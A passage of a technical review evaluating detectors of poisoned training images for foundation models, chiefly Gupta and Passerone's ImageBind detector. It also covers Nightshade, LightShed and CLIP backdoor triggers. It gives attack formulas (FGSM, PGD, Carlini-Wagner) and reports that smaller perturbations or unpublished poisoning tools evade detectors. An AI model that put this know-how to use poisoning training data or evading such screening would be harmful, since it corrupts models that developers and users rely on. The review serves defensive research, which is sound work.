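| 4 | Clean | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 5 | Clean | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 6 | Attacked | 0.1 | 0.17 |

If every weight is 1 and b is 0, the attacked images contribute 1.81 and the clean ones −1.11. The score is 0.70, so the SVM flags the new image.

The main assumption is that images with similar embeddings usually belong to the same class. How similar they have to be depends on γ. With γ = 1, the kernel never falls below about 0.02 for embeddings of length 1, so every support vector affects the score of every new image and the boundary stays smooth. With γ = 100, two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would have a kernel value of about 0.000000002, so each training image would affect only the scores of its near-copies, and the SVM would do little more than memorise the training set. According to *Support Vector Machines*, a guide to the software library scikit-learn, SVMs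 remain effective when dimensions outnumber examples, but the choice of kernel and of the penalty for errors becomes crucial if the gap is large. An SVM's score is not a probability, but screening needs only a ranking and a threshold.

**K-nearest neighbours** requires no fitting. It finds the k training images closest to the new one and takes a vote. Gupta and Passerone use k = 5 and give each neighbour an equal vote. For embeddings of length 1, the closest images by ordinary distance are also those with the highest cosine similarity. In the example, the five nearest are images 1 to 5, of which three are clean and two attacked. The two attacked images are much closer to the new one, but all five votes count equally, so the detector keeps an image that the SVM would have discarded.

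*SAGE* uses a vote in which closer images count for more. Its score is

s(x) = Σ_poisoned exp(τ cos(x_i, x)) / Σ_all exp(τ cos(x_i, x))

With τ = 2, the votes are proportional to the kernel values in the table, and the new image scores 1.81 / 2.92 = 0.62. This voting rule is close to the SVM's, but it doesn't require learning individual weights from the few verified examples.

Neighbour voting assumes that the difference between clean and attacked images affects distances more than other differences do. With 100 training images from ten classes, there are on average only five clean and five attacked examples of each class, so the nearest neighbours of a dog picture may be other dog pictures, whether or not they were attacked. The type of camera can affect distances too. When Ramos and colleagues looked up the ten nearest neighbours of Flickr photographs, 70% came from the same type of camera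 (smartphone or not) with CLIP, compared with 54% with DINOv2. *SAGE* trains its own encoder to place similar images close together, because the training of off-the-shelf encoders makes classes easy to separate with a flat boundary but doesn't guarantee that similar images lie close together.

If five neighbours vote with equal weight, the score can also take only six values, from 0 to 5 attacked neighbours. If requiring all five still produces too many false alarms, the defender can't raise the threshold further.

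**Random forest.** A decision tree sorts images through a series of tests, each of which compares one number in the embedding with a cut-off. At the end of each path is a group of training images, and the share of them that are attacked becomes the tree's estimate p_t(x) for any new image that follows the same path. A random forest averages T such trees:

p(x) = (1/T) Σ p_t(x)

and flags the image if the average exceeds the threshold, typically 0.5. Each tree learns from a random resample of the training images, and each test can use only a random selection of the numbers. Gupta and Passerone use 30 trees, and each test chooses from 32 of the 1,024 numbers. They require at least two training images at the end of each path, which limits memorisation a little.

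A forest works best when a few numbers in the embedding carry most of the signal, but an attack may spread its effect across many of them. Suppose an attacked copy has a cosine of 0.9 with its original, or a distance of 0.45. If all 1,024 numbers share the change equally, each moves by only 0.014, while a typical number in the embedding is about 0.03 in size. Testing any one number would therefore reveal little. An SVM adds up small changes across the whole embedding, but a forest has to approximate the same boundary with many separate cut-offs, and a few hundred images are enough for only a few tests per tree.

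**Gaussian naive Bayes.** This classifier describes each class by the mean μ and variance σ² of every number in the embedding. It assumes that each number follows a bell curve within a class and that the numbers vary independently of one another. With equally common classes, the score is

Σ_j log [ N(x_j; μ_attacked,j, σ²_attacked,j) / N(x_j; μ_clean,j, σ²_clean,j) ]

where N is the height of the bell curve at x_j. An image with a positive score fits the attacked class better.

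The independence assumption is surely false for embeddings, but it keeps the number of estimates manageable. The method needs only 4,096, a mean and a variance for each number in each class. Describing how all the numbers vary together would take more than 500,000 estimates per class, far too many for a few hundred images. Assuming independence also makes the classifier treat related numbers as separate evidence, so its probabilities tend to be much too close to 0 or 1. They can still rank images well, but a score of 99.9% does not mean that an image has a 99.9% chance of being poisoned.

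Gupta and Passerone's search also selected strong smoothing, which adds 0.658 times the largest variance to every variance and so makes the variances fairly similar. The classifier then mainly checks whether an image's embedding is closer to the average attacked embedding or to the average clean one. This can work only if the attack moves most embeddings in roughly the same direction.

### Learning from clean images alone

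A one-class detector needs no attacked copies. It learns what clean images look like and flags whatever doesn't fit. Gupta and Passerone plan to build one with a one-class SVM, which uses the same kernel as the ordinary kind:

g(x) = Σ α_i K(x_i, x) − ρ

The training images x_i are all clean, and their weights add up to 1. The detector flags x if g(x) is negative. The user chooses ν, the maximum share of training images that can fall outside the boundary, and training then sets the weights and the cut-off ρ. In the earlier example, only images 3, 4 and 5 would remain. With equal weights, the new image gets a kernel average of 0.37, so the detector would flag it if the cut-off were 0.5.

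But a harmless X-ray or cartoon that also had a cosine of 0.5 with every training image would get the same score. As *SAGE* points out, a defence built only from clean data has to treat every deviation as suspicious, whereas examples of poison show which deviations matter. Web images deviate from any small reference set in countless harmless ways. A one-class detector isn't tied to a particular attack, because it doesn't train on poisoned images, but it is harder to tune, because checking which γ separates the classes requires attacked images.

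Krakover and colleagues measure only certain kinds of deviation, which they describe in ten short texts such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". They use CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each text and each of 200 clean images, then find the direction in which these ten similarities vary most among the clean images. A new image's score is its position along that direction. The fitting uses no attacked images, but the choice of texts may still depend on them. One text with a similar meaning separated clean and attacked images poorly, and finding that out requires testing it on attacked images.

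### Keeping each copy with its original

In the two-class design, every attacked image is paired with the clean photograph it came from. Training on both images in each pair makes each subject appear equally often under both labels, so the classifier can't use the subject to guess the label. But if a random split puts one image of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the test no longer resembles real screening.

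On the web, a detector will almost never have the clean original of a poisoned image. Split twins, where the clean original is in the training set and its poisoned copy is in the test set, therefore usually make a test too easy. The classifier can place its boundary just beyond the original's position, whereas with an unfamiliar image it has to separate the effect of the attack from differences in subject, lighting and camera. Split twins can also make a test too hard, because in a neighbour vote the closest image to a poisoned copy may be its own original, which counts as a vote for "clean". If the developer chooses the detector's settings on such a split, that choice is distorted in the same way.

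Gupta and Passerone pool their 500 originals and 500 copies before dividing them and do not mention keeping each original with its copy. In a random half-and-half split, about half of the test images would have their counterpart in the training set. In one of their tests, Yang and colleagues randomly split 500 clean images and 500 attacked copies 80/20, which would put the counterparts of about 160 of the 200 test images in the training set. They also describe the detector in that test as already trained, so it is unclear whether the training set had any effect.

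The remedy is to split the original images first, then make the attacked copies separately for each part. Stein and colleagues do this by using the training and test sets supplied with their data. Web images need more care because near-duplicates and pictures by the same photographer can cause a similar problem. In their camera-recognition tests, Ramos and colleagues put all of each photographer's pictures on the same side of the split.

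## How well did the ImageBind detector do, and which classifier was best?

Gupta and Passerone's detector was almost perfect on new images altered with PGD, the attack used in its training data. The support vector machine was the best of their four classifiers by a small margin. The detector did worse on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes an image far less. Nobody trained a model on the altered images, so the results show how well the detector finds adversarial noise, but not whether that noise would poison a model.

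### How the three attacks work

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an image in a single step. It works out, for each colour value in the image, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the network's error. Then it moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

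x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, and L the loss, which measures the network's error. The method works because an image has many values. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the best-known example, in which a network is 57.7% confident that an image shows a panda and, after the attack, 99.3% confident that it shows a gibbon. In that example ε was 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

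PGD repeats this step many times with a smaller step size α:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

After each step, Π pulls back any colour value that has moved more than ε from the original. Several short steps usually do more damage than one long one because the harmful direction changes as the image changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images, and the final loss varied very little between runs. They conjecture that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better within the same limit. PGD's objective does not reward keeping changes smaller than that limit.

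The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the size of the change part of the goal. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is positive until the network chooses the attacker's target class, and zero or negative afterwards. The constant c sets how much a successful attack counts compared with a small change. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still works, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value they try. The attack is therefore slower than FGSM, but it still takes no more than a few minutes per image.

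The Carlini-Wagner attack always succeeded on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. When any wrong class counted as success, the average length of the change, ‖δ‖₂, was 0.32, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. FGSM with ε = 0.1 would change a picture of that size by a length of about 52, which is about 160 times as much.

### A large perturbation radius

Gupta and Passerone set ε, the perturbation radius, to 0.1 for both FGSM and PGD. They say they chose this value empirically but give no results for others. They tried both attacks on 13,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes that ConvNeXt recognises almost perfectly. ConvNeXt's accuracy was 99.57% on the originals, 91.16% after FGSM and 8.45% after PGD. They therefore used PGD for the training data and for all the large tests.

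If the radius of 0.1 applies to colour values from 0 to 1, it allows changes of about 25 steps out of 255, which would often be visible, at least in smooth areas such as sky. ImageNet classifiers usually rescale colour values before processing them, and if the radius applies to the rescaled values, the limit is only about 6 steps. The paper doesn't specify which scale the radius uses.

The radius matters because an attacker can often succeed with a much smaller one. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tested a simple detector that measures the strength of each frequency in an image and passes the measurements to a random forest. They used AutoAttack, a series of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD, to alter ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. The table gives their results for several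 limits. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and guessing scores about 50% on an even mixture of clean and altered images.

| Largest change to a colour value | Altered images that fooled the network | Detector's F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8/255 | 100% | 85.5% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 72.4% |
| 2/255 | 98.5% | 57.3% |
| 1/255 | 100% | 52.0% |

Reducing the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 1/255 didn't weaken the attack, but it made the detector useless. A second version used the attacked network's internal features and still scored 81% at 1/255, but someone screening web images doesn't know which network an attacker used. Lorenz and colleagues call even 8/255 unrealistically strong. ImageBind's embeddings may well be more sensitive to faint noise than these frequency measurements are, but Gupta and Passerone tested PGD at only one radius, so their results can't show whether this is true.

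### The test on held-out images

The first test used the 500 clean photographs and 500 PGD copies from the previous section. Gupta and Passerone trained each type of classifier on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of these 1,000 images, which gave them twenty detectors, and tested each one on the remaining images. The table shows accuracy, with the number of misclassified images in brackets.

| Classifier | 100 training images | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
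|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Random forest | – | 98.50% (12) | 98.71% (9) | 98.83% (7) | 99.40% (3) |
| Naive Bayes | 98.67% (12) | 99.25% (6) | 99.14% (6) | 99.17% (5) | 99.00% (5) |
| K-nearest neighbours | 96.67% (30) | 99.00% (8) | 99.57% (3) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

The classifier settings in the previous section came from a grid search, which tries every combination of listed values and keeps the best. The search also limited the random forest's trees to a depth of 50 tests and let them split only groups of at least ten training images. Gupta and Passerone don't mention using separate images for the search. If they compared settings on the test images, the scores in the table are somewhat too high.

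Gupta and Passerone attribute the support vector machine's lead to its strength on data with more dimensions than examples. This is plausible, and the lead is clearest with the least training data. With 100 training images, the support vector machine made no errors and neighbour voting made 30. With 500, neither made any, and the worst of the four classifiers made five. The paper reports only one result for each training size, and a different random split could easily change the order of classifiers whose error counts differ by only two or three.

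Every classifier did well, which is more important than which one was best. Naive Bayes with strong smoothing can work only if the attack moves most embeddings in roughly the same direction, so its 99% accuracy suggests that PGD does this by a clear margin. The choice of classifier hardly matters when the shift is that consistent.

Gupta and Passerone also mapped the embeddings using t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat picture while trying to keep neighbours together. They see a clear distinction between clean and altered images in these maps. With the maps, they report Kullback-Leibler divergences of 3.12 for the 26,000 images from the larger set and 0.71 for the smaller set. In t-SNE, this divergence measures how badly the flat picture distorts the original neighbourhoods. It would have a value whether or not clean and altered images were separate, so these numbers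 are not evidence for the distinction.

The split between training and test images probably separated many originals from their copies, but this can't explain why the support vector machine classified all 900 test images correctly. With 100 training images, only about 90 of the test images would have had their counterpart in the training set.

About 450 of those 900 test images were clean, too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 0.66%. At that rate, the detector would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the clean images.

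### More ImageNet photographs, and faces

Gupta and Passerone then ran all twenty detectors on three much larger collections, each with equal numbers of clean and altered images.

| Collection | Clean images | Altered images | Network that PGD attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes | 13,000 | 13,000 | ConvNeXt |
| TrueFace | 5,000 | 5,000 | Four-layer network |
| 140K RealFace | 70,000 | 70,000 | Four-layer network |

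The paper gives two sizes for TrueFace. One passage lists 2,500 real images, while the results chart shows 5,000 clean and 5,000 altered ones. The chart's figures are probably right, because only they fit the paper's total of 176,200 test images, which includes the 200 images for the tests on new attacks.

The paper reports that the support vector machine did best on all three collections, but it presents the results in charts and gives no scores in the text. The text therefore does not show how large the support vector machine's lead was or how much its accuracy fell on faces. It also does not rank the other classifiers or give separate rates for missed images and false alarms.

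The ImageNet test repeats the first one on a larger scale, with the same ten classes, attack and attacked network. Its photographs come from a separate set, so the detector had not trained on the original of any altered image, which removes the problem of split pairs. The 13,000 clean images also make the test much better for measuring false alarms, since they can reveal rates that a few hundred would miss, but the text does not give the false positive rate.

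The face tests change both the source of the images and the network that PGD attacked. The new network is a simple four-layer one with 103 million parameters, about half as many as ConvNeXt. If the detector had learned a noise pattern specific to ConvNeXt, it should have done badly on the faces. Good performance would suggest that PGD changes embeddings in a similar way whichever network it targets. The paper doesn't give the radius for the face images or report how often the four-layer network misclassified them, so their noise may have been easier or harder to detect than that in the ImageNet pictures.

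TrueFace adds a further difficulty because its pictures have been shared on social media. Social networks typically compress and resize uploads, which can make a detector less accurate. Boato, Pasquini and Stefani found in *TrueFace* that synthetic-face detectors performed poorly on shared images even when they had done extremely well on unshared ones. The full dataset holds 210,000 real and synthetic faces shared on Facebook, Telegram and Twitter, according to MMLab's *published datasets*, a list from a laboratory at the University of Trento. Gupta and Passerone used only the real faces. TrueFace is therefore a sensible check on whether the ImageBind detector mistakes ordinary processing for an attack.

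Gupta and Passerone added the PGD noise to pictures that had already been through a social network, so they didn't test whether the detector can find an attack after the noise itself has been compressed or resized. That would happen if an attacker posted altered pictures on social media. Compression might remove the noise, or it might leave enough to affect training but too little to detect. Attackers can avoid this processing by posting the pictures on their own websites.

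Both face collections also contain only faces, while a web crawl includes diagrams, screenshots, product photographs, scans and drawings. A detector trained on 500 or fewer images from ten ImageNet classes might flag many of these, and tests on faces can't measure how often that would happen. All three tests used only PGD.

### FGSM and Carlini-Wagner images

To test the detectors on new attacks, Gupta and Passerone altered ImageNet photographs with FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, using 100 images for each attack. They describe performance as good on FGSM and relatively lower on Carlini-Wagner, but again give no scores, and they don't say which classifier did best. They therefore report the support vector machine as the best of the four only on PGD images.

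FGSM is hardly a new attack for a detector trained on PGD. It is a single step of the same procedure, and it moves almost every colour value by the full radius, so its noise is at least as strong. Most of the FGSM images may not have worked as attacks, since ConvNeXt still classified 91% of its pictures correctly after FGSM at a radius of 0.1. If the 100 test images were a random sample of images made in the same way, only about nine of them would have fooled ConvNeXt. The detector would still have recognised the noise, but mostly in images that were harmless even to the network under attack.

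Carlini-Wagner is a much better test of whether the detector can handle unfamiliar attacks. Gupta and Passerone attribute the detector's weaker result on it to the attack's search for the smallest change that works, and results from other detectors support this explanation. Krakover and colleagues' simple CLIP detector had the same difficulty, as the previous section described. Lorenz and colleagues' random forest, which used the frequencies of 128-pixel ImageNet photographs, caught 97% of PGD images, and 85% of the images it flagged were altered. It caught 59% of Carlini-Wagner images, and 50% of the images it flagged were altered, which is what guessing would achieve on an even mixture of altered and unaltered images. Larger images made PGD easier for that detector to find, but made little difference for Carlini-Wagner.

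Gupta and Passerone don't report which version of the Carlini-Wagner attack they used or its confidence setting, so the strength of the attack images in their test is unknown. The three versions minimise the number of altered pixels, the overall length of the change, or the largest change to any value. Raising the confidence setting makes the network more confident in the wrong answer but requires a larger change to the image. A detector could perform quite differently across these versions and settings.

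With 100 images per attack, even exact scores would give only a rough estimate of a detector's true recall. If it caught 70 of the images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 78%, and if it caught 90, from about 83% to 94%. A difference of a few points between classifiers would therefore be very weak evidence that one is better.

These two tests also contained no clean images, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. In one of Lorenz and colleagues' experiments, a detector came close to flagging everything. On 32-pixel ImageNet photographs, a version of their detector that used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, caught 99.7% of the Carlini-Wagner images. But its F1 score shows that only half of the images it flagged were altered, so on an even mixture of clean and altered images it must have flagged almost every clean image too.

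The ImageBind detector probably didn't behave that way, since the same detectors had already sorted the 13,000 clean ImageNet photographs from which the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner images were made. But their false positive rate on those photographs at the same threshold isn't reported, so a reader can't tell whether a better score on the new attacks came from recognising them or from flagging more images of every kind.

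### The proposed ensemble

To deal with attacks such as Carlini-Wagner, Gupta and Passerone propose an ensemble of detectors, each specialising in a different type of altered image. In their abstract, they present being able to add new detectors easily as a strength of the design, but they did not build an ensemble and leave that for later work.

Adding a detector takes little extra computation because all the detectors can share one set of ImageBind embeddings, but the false alarms add up. If ten detectors each flag 1% of clean images, their mistakes are independent, and a single alarm is enough to discard an image, the ensemble would discard almost 10% of the clean data. Raising each detector's threshold would reduce this loss but let more altered images through.

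Training a detector specifically on Carlini-Wagner images would help only if the attack changes ImageBind's embeddings in a consistent way. Lorenz and colleagues apparently trained a separate detector for each attack, and their Carlini-Wagner detector still did no better than guessing. Embeddings might retain more of the attack than frequency measurements do. Researchers could check this with a fairly small experiment, training the support vector machine on a few hundred Carlini-Wagner images and their originals, then testing it on new pairs.

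## Are the images in these tests really poison?

Gupta and Passerone tested their detector on images altered to fool a trained classifier, not on images known to corrupt a model during training. A detector that does well on such a test can still discard harmless images and keep harmful ones.

Tests on images with triggers have a similar weakness. Stein and colleagues stamped triggers onto traffic signs and onto CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They state that they trained no model on these images. They stamped pictures of every class, so training a model on them with their true labels would not teach it to link the trigger to any one class.

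Their images are still more like real poison than PGD images are, because the triggers come from published backdoor attacks, and a detector that recognises a stamped trigger should recognise it whatever the image's label. Their results don't show which of the detector's misses matter, though. The detector had the most trouble finding the trigger made of scattered pixels, but without a training run nobody knows whether that trigger would work on a model trained on web images.

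### Adversarial examples as poison

Adversarial examples can ruin a model if they make up the whole training set. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) consider someone who wants to make a dataset useless for training. A social media company, for instance, might alter its users' photographs before publishing them so that nobody can train on scraped copies.

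Ideally, the attacker would choose the changes that cause the most errors in a model trained on the altered images. That is impractical for a neural network, because it would mean working back through the whole training run for every adjustment. Fowl and colleagues instead train one network on clean data, freeze its parameters θ*, and look for the changes δ_i that solve

maximise Σ L(F(x_i + δ_i; θ*), y_i) subject to ‖δ_i‖_∞ ≤ ε

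where F is the network, x_i a training image, y_i its correct label and L the network's error. This is ordinary PGD, applied to every training image for 250 steps. The labels stay correct. A second network then learns from the altered images alone, starting from random parameters, and Fowl and colleagues test it on clean images.

Another version pushes all the images of one class towards the same wrong class. The table shows the second network's accuracy on clean test images.

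| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 94.6% | 66.6% |
| Random noise, ε = 8/255 | 90.5% | – |
| PGD towards any wrong class, ε = 4/255 | 40.1% | 45.1% |
| PGD towards any wrong class, ε = 8/255 | 6.3% | 36.6% |
| PGD towards one wrong class, ε = 4/255 | 23.8% | 3.6% |
| PGD towards one wrong class, ε = 8/255 | 7.3% | 1.5% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, so some of these networks did worse than chance. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of network the victim will train, because noise made with one architecture was about as damaging to four others.

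Random noise with the same limit caused a drop of only four points. The damage therefore depends on the pattern of the noise, and a detector that flags any noisy picture would discard many nearly harmless images.

Fowl and colleagues explain the damage as hidden mislabelling. When PGD alters a picture of a dog to make the first network classify it as a cat, it adds faint features that networks use to recognise cats. The picture is still labelled "dog", so the second network learns to associate those features with dogs, and later it classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Two findings support this explanation. The second network confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had linked. And when Fowl and colleagues relabelled the altered images with the first network's wrong predictions, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 6% to 76%.

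Unlearnable examples, another technique from 2021, have the same purpose but use the opposite kind of noise. The noise lowers the network's error on each training image, which leaves little error for the network to reduce by learning from the picture itself. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on unlearnable examples reached 19.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Developers can undo much of the damage from either technique. Adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples throughout training so that the network learns to resist them, brought accuracy on PGD-poisoned CIFAR-10 back to 83%. But it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on clean data. Later work on this family of attacks restored much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 just by compressing the images.

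### How much of the data the attacker must alter

In all those tests, the attacker altered every training image. Fowl and colleagues also trained models on a mix of altered and clean images, and compared them with models trained on the clean images alone.

| Share altered | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, whole mixture | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, whole mixture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
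| 90% | 82.3% | 85.3% | 45.2% | 47.8% |
| 80% | 87.9% | 88.2% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 64.7% | 64.0% |

The altered images neither helped nor harmed the network much. Even with 90% of CIFAR-10 altered, it classified 85% of clean images correctly. With 20% altered, its accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of a network trained on the full clean dataset. Fowl and colleagues conclude that altered images are useless for training. That is what a company protecting its photographs wants, but an attacker who wants to harm someone else's model needs images that make the model worse.

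An attacker on the open web is unlikely to control 20% of a large dataset. Even buying every expired domain in LAION-400M would have given an attacker control of less than 1% of it. At such rates, adding PGD noise to unrelated images would probably have no measurable effect on a model's overall accuracy.

The attack is more realistic when it targets a few classes. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others unchanged. The network's accuracy on the 50 people fell from 86% to 8%. These 50 were only about 0.5% of the people in the dataset, but the attacker controlled every training photograph of them. If the developer had also collected clean photographs of them, the attack would probably have done much less damage, as it did in the mixed datasets.

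These experiments don't settle whether Gupta and Passerone's images are poison. Their PGD noise is probably at least as strong as Fowl and colleagues', so it might well ruin a classifier trained only on their images. But Gupta and Passerone want to protect foundation models, including ones like DINOv2 that learn from images alone. Fowl and colleagues' attack works by making a classifier associate the wrong features with a label, and DINOv2's training has no labels. A CLIP model learns from captions, which could play the same role as labels, but neither paper tests this.

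The damage also depends on the type of attack. With the same limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, a common network design, reached 6% accuracy after training on PGD images and 76% after training on FGSM images, so the FGSM images were much weaker poison. An entry for Carlini-Wagner shows 48%, but it appears to combine that attack's objective with PGD's usual limit instead of searching for the smallest change that works. The minimal version, which was harder for Gupta and Passerone's detector to catch, might do little damage in training, in which case missing it would matter less than their results suggest.

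### Nightshade

Shan and colleagues made Nightshade, a free program that artists can use to poison their own pictures. Unlike Gupta and Passerone, they trained image generators on the altered pictures and measured the damage.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe Nightshade, a method much like Shadowcast's fuel-light attack but aimed at image generators. To corrupt the word "dog", Nightshade uses an image generator to make a picture of an unrelated concept, such as "cat". It then changes an artist's picture of a dog so that an encoder represents it more like the generated cat, while keeping the visible change small.

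Nightshade needs far fewer images than Fowl and colleagues' attack because it targets one concept at a time, and most concepts appear in only a small fraction of a web dataset. According to Martin and colleagues, a few tens of poisoned images can noticeably change what a model learns about a concept. The damage also spreads to related words, so poisoning "dog" can affect "puppy" and "wolf". As in the face-recognition test, the attacker's share of the images of one subject matters more than the attacker's share of the whole dataset.

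Poison of this kind may already be common on the web. People have downloaded Nightshade and a related program, Glaze, more than 8.8 million times, according to the project page for LightShed, a detector of such images. The download count doesn't measure how many altered images people have posted, and it includes Glaze, which hides an artist's style from anyone who trains a model to imitate it but doesn't try to corrupt a concept for every user.

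### LightShed

LightShed is a detector trained on images from the protection programs themselves, which anyone can download and use to make as many altered images as training requires. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) report that LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and cleared 100% of clean ones.

Instead of sorting embeddings, LightShed tries to reconstruct the noise. Martin and colleagues describe its main part as an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a compact form and builds an output from it. LightShed's autoencoder learns to suppress the content of the picture and output only an estimate of the added noise, δ̂. The detector then computes the Shannon entropy of that estimate:

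H(δ̂) = −Σ p_v log p_v

where p_v is the share of the estimate's values that equal v. A blank estimate has an entropy of 0, and a varied one scores higher. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the image and can subtract the estimated noise to clean it.

Foerster and colleagues call this an attack because it lets a developer train on pictures whose owners tried to prevent that. A developer who only wants to keep poison out can discard the flagged images, which is also what the artists wanted.

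LightShed's score on Nightshade is the best evidence in this field that a detector can find images of a kind known to poison a model. But LightShed had trained on Nightshade before the test, and Nightshade's noise has a regular structure. An attacker could write new software without publishing it for others to train detectors on.

Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed generalises across protection programs, so a single model can recognise the images they alter. However, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that LightShed failed to remove the noise added by Mist, a program that interferes with how image generators learn to remove noise. In a user study, participants preferred more than 85% of clean images to LightShed's versions. These results measure how well LightShed cleans images, so it could still recognise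 Mist images that it can't repair.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma tested detection by adding several kinds of noise to a clean image through masks of different shapes and strengths, then running LightShed on the results with its original threshold of about 0.07.

| Added noise | Flagged |
|---|---:|
| Random noise | 77.1% |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
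| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0% |
| Noise taken from Glaze | 50.0% |
| Noise taken from Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Noise from Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |

The masks weakened and reshaped the noise, so the Glaze and Nightshade figures don't measure how well LightShed detects ordinary output from those programs. The percentages are also consistent with only 48 test images per row. Still, LightShed flagged plain random noise more often than noise from Glaze. Random noise did little harm to classifiers in Fowl and colleagues' experiments, and ordinary photographs taken in poor light contain similar noise. A detector that never flags a clean digital illustration could still produce many false alarms on a web crawl.

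### Filter, retrain and measure

A convincing test of a screening method has to include training. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the clean dataset. Record its ordinary accuracy, and how often it gives the attacker's chosen output anyway.
2. Add the poison and train again with no defence. If the attack doesn't work, the added images are not effective poison at that rate, and finding them proves little.
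3. Run the detector on the poisoned dataset and delete everything it flags.
4. Train on the remaining data with the same settings, then measure the attack success rate and ordinary accuracy.
5. Go back to the poisoned dataset, delete the same number of images at random, and repeat the training and measurements.

The fifth step controls for the effect of having less data. Suppose an attacker hides 300 poisoned images in a dataset, and a filter discards 90% of the dataset. Deleting the same share at random would leave about 30 poisoned images, which might be too few for the attack to work. If the attack also fails after random deletion, its failure after filtering is not evidence that the filter can recognise poison.

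Ordinary accuracy may not reveal such a wasteful filter. Fowl and colleagues found that a network trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 reached 92.5% accuracy, only about two points less than one trained on the full dataset. A better check is to run the filter on a dataset with no poison, where every image it deletes is a mistake.

Li and colleagues come closest to this standard. When they retrain after filtering, the attack almost disappears in 13 of their 19 test settings. They also compare their filter with a control that removes the same number of examples. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* also retrains models on filtered data.

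Repeating the full procedure on billions of images would take too much compute. A practical compromise is to run it on a few million pairs and measure false alarms separately on a large sample of web images. The first part still takes a lot of compute, as Carlini and Terzis found with their backdoor experiments. Checking on a small dataset that the test images can poison a model at all would take much less, but most studies of image detectors skip even that.

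| Study | Images the detector should find | Has anyone trained a model on such images? |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Passerone | Photographs altered with PGD, FGSM or Carlini-Wagner | Not in this study |
| Krakover and colleagues | Photographs altered to fool a classifier | Not in this study |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Photographs altered to fool a classifier | Not in this study |
| Stein and colleagues | Small photographs and traffic signs stamped with triggers | Not in this study |
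| Foerster and colleagues | Pictures altered with Nightshade, Glaze and similar programs | Yes, Nightshade's makers did |
| *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* | Image-caption pairs carrying a backdoor | Yes, before and after filtering |
| Li and colleagues | Poisoned image-text pairs from 19 test settings | Yes, before and after filtering |

Only two detectors in the table, Gupta and Passerone's and Stein and colleagues', learn from a frozen encoder's embeddings of labelled examples. Neither study shows that deleting the flagged images would stop an attack. The evidence from retraining comes from other methods, which need no labelled poison.

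## Do detectors work on attacks and image sources absent from their training?

Detectors usually work on a new attack if it leaves traces in an image similar to those of the attacks they were trained on. They do worse when the new attack changes the image only as much as it needs to succeed, or scatters its trigger over a few pixels. A new image source often causes false alarms, because a threshold that suits one collection of clean images can be badly wrong for another.

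Stein and colleagues tested detectors on backdoor triggers. The other studies below used adversarial examples. None of them trained a model on the altered images.

### Triggers left out of training

The detector that Stein and colleagues built uses the image and text encoders of a frozen CLIP model. It compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of two short texts, one ending in "clean" and the other in "backdoored", and labels the image according to the closer text. Both texts initially begin with "a photo of", and CLIP represents each of these three words as a list of 512 numbers. Training, called prompt tuning, freely adjusts only these 1,536 numbers until the two texts separate clean images from stamped ones.

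If v is the image's embedding, and t_b and t_c are the embeddings of the "backdoored" and "clean" texts, the detector flags the image when

v · (t_b − t_c) > 0

The two text embeddings don't change from image to image, so the decision boundary is flat, like a linear classifier's. The text encoder only limits which boundaries training can reach.

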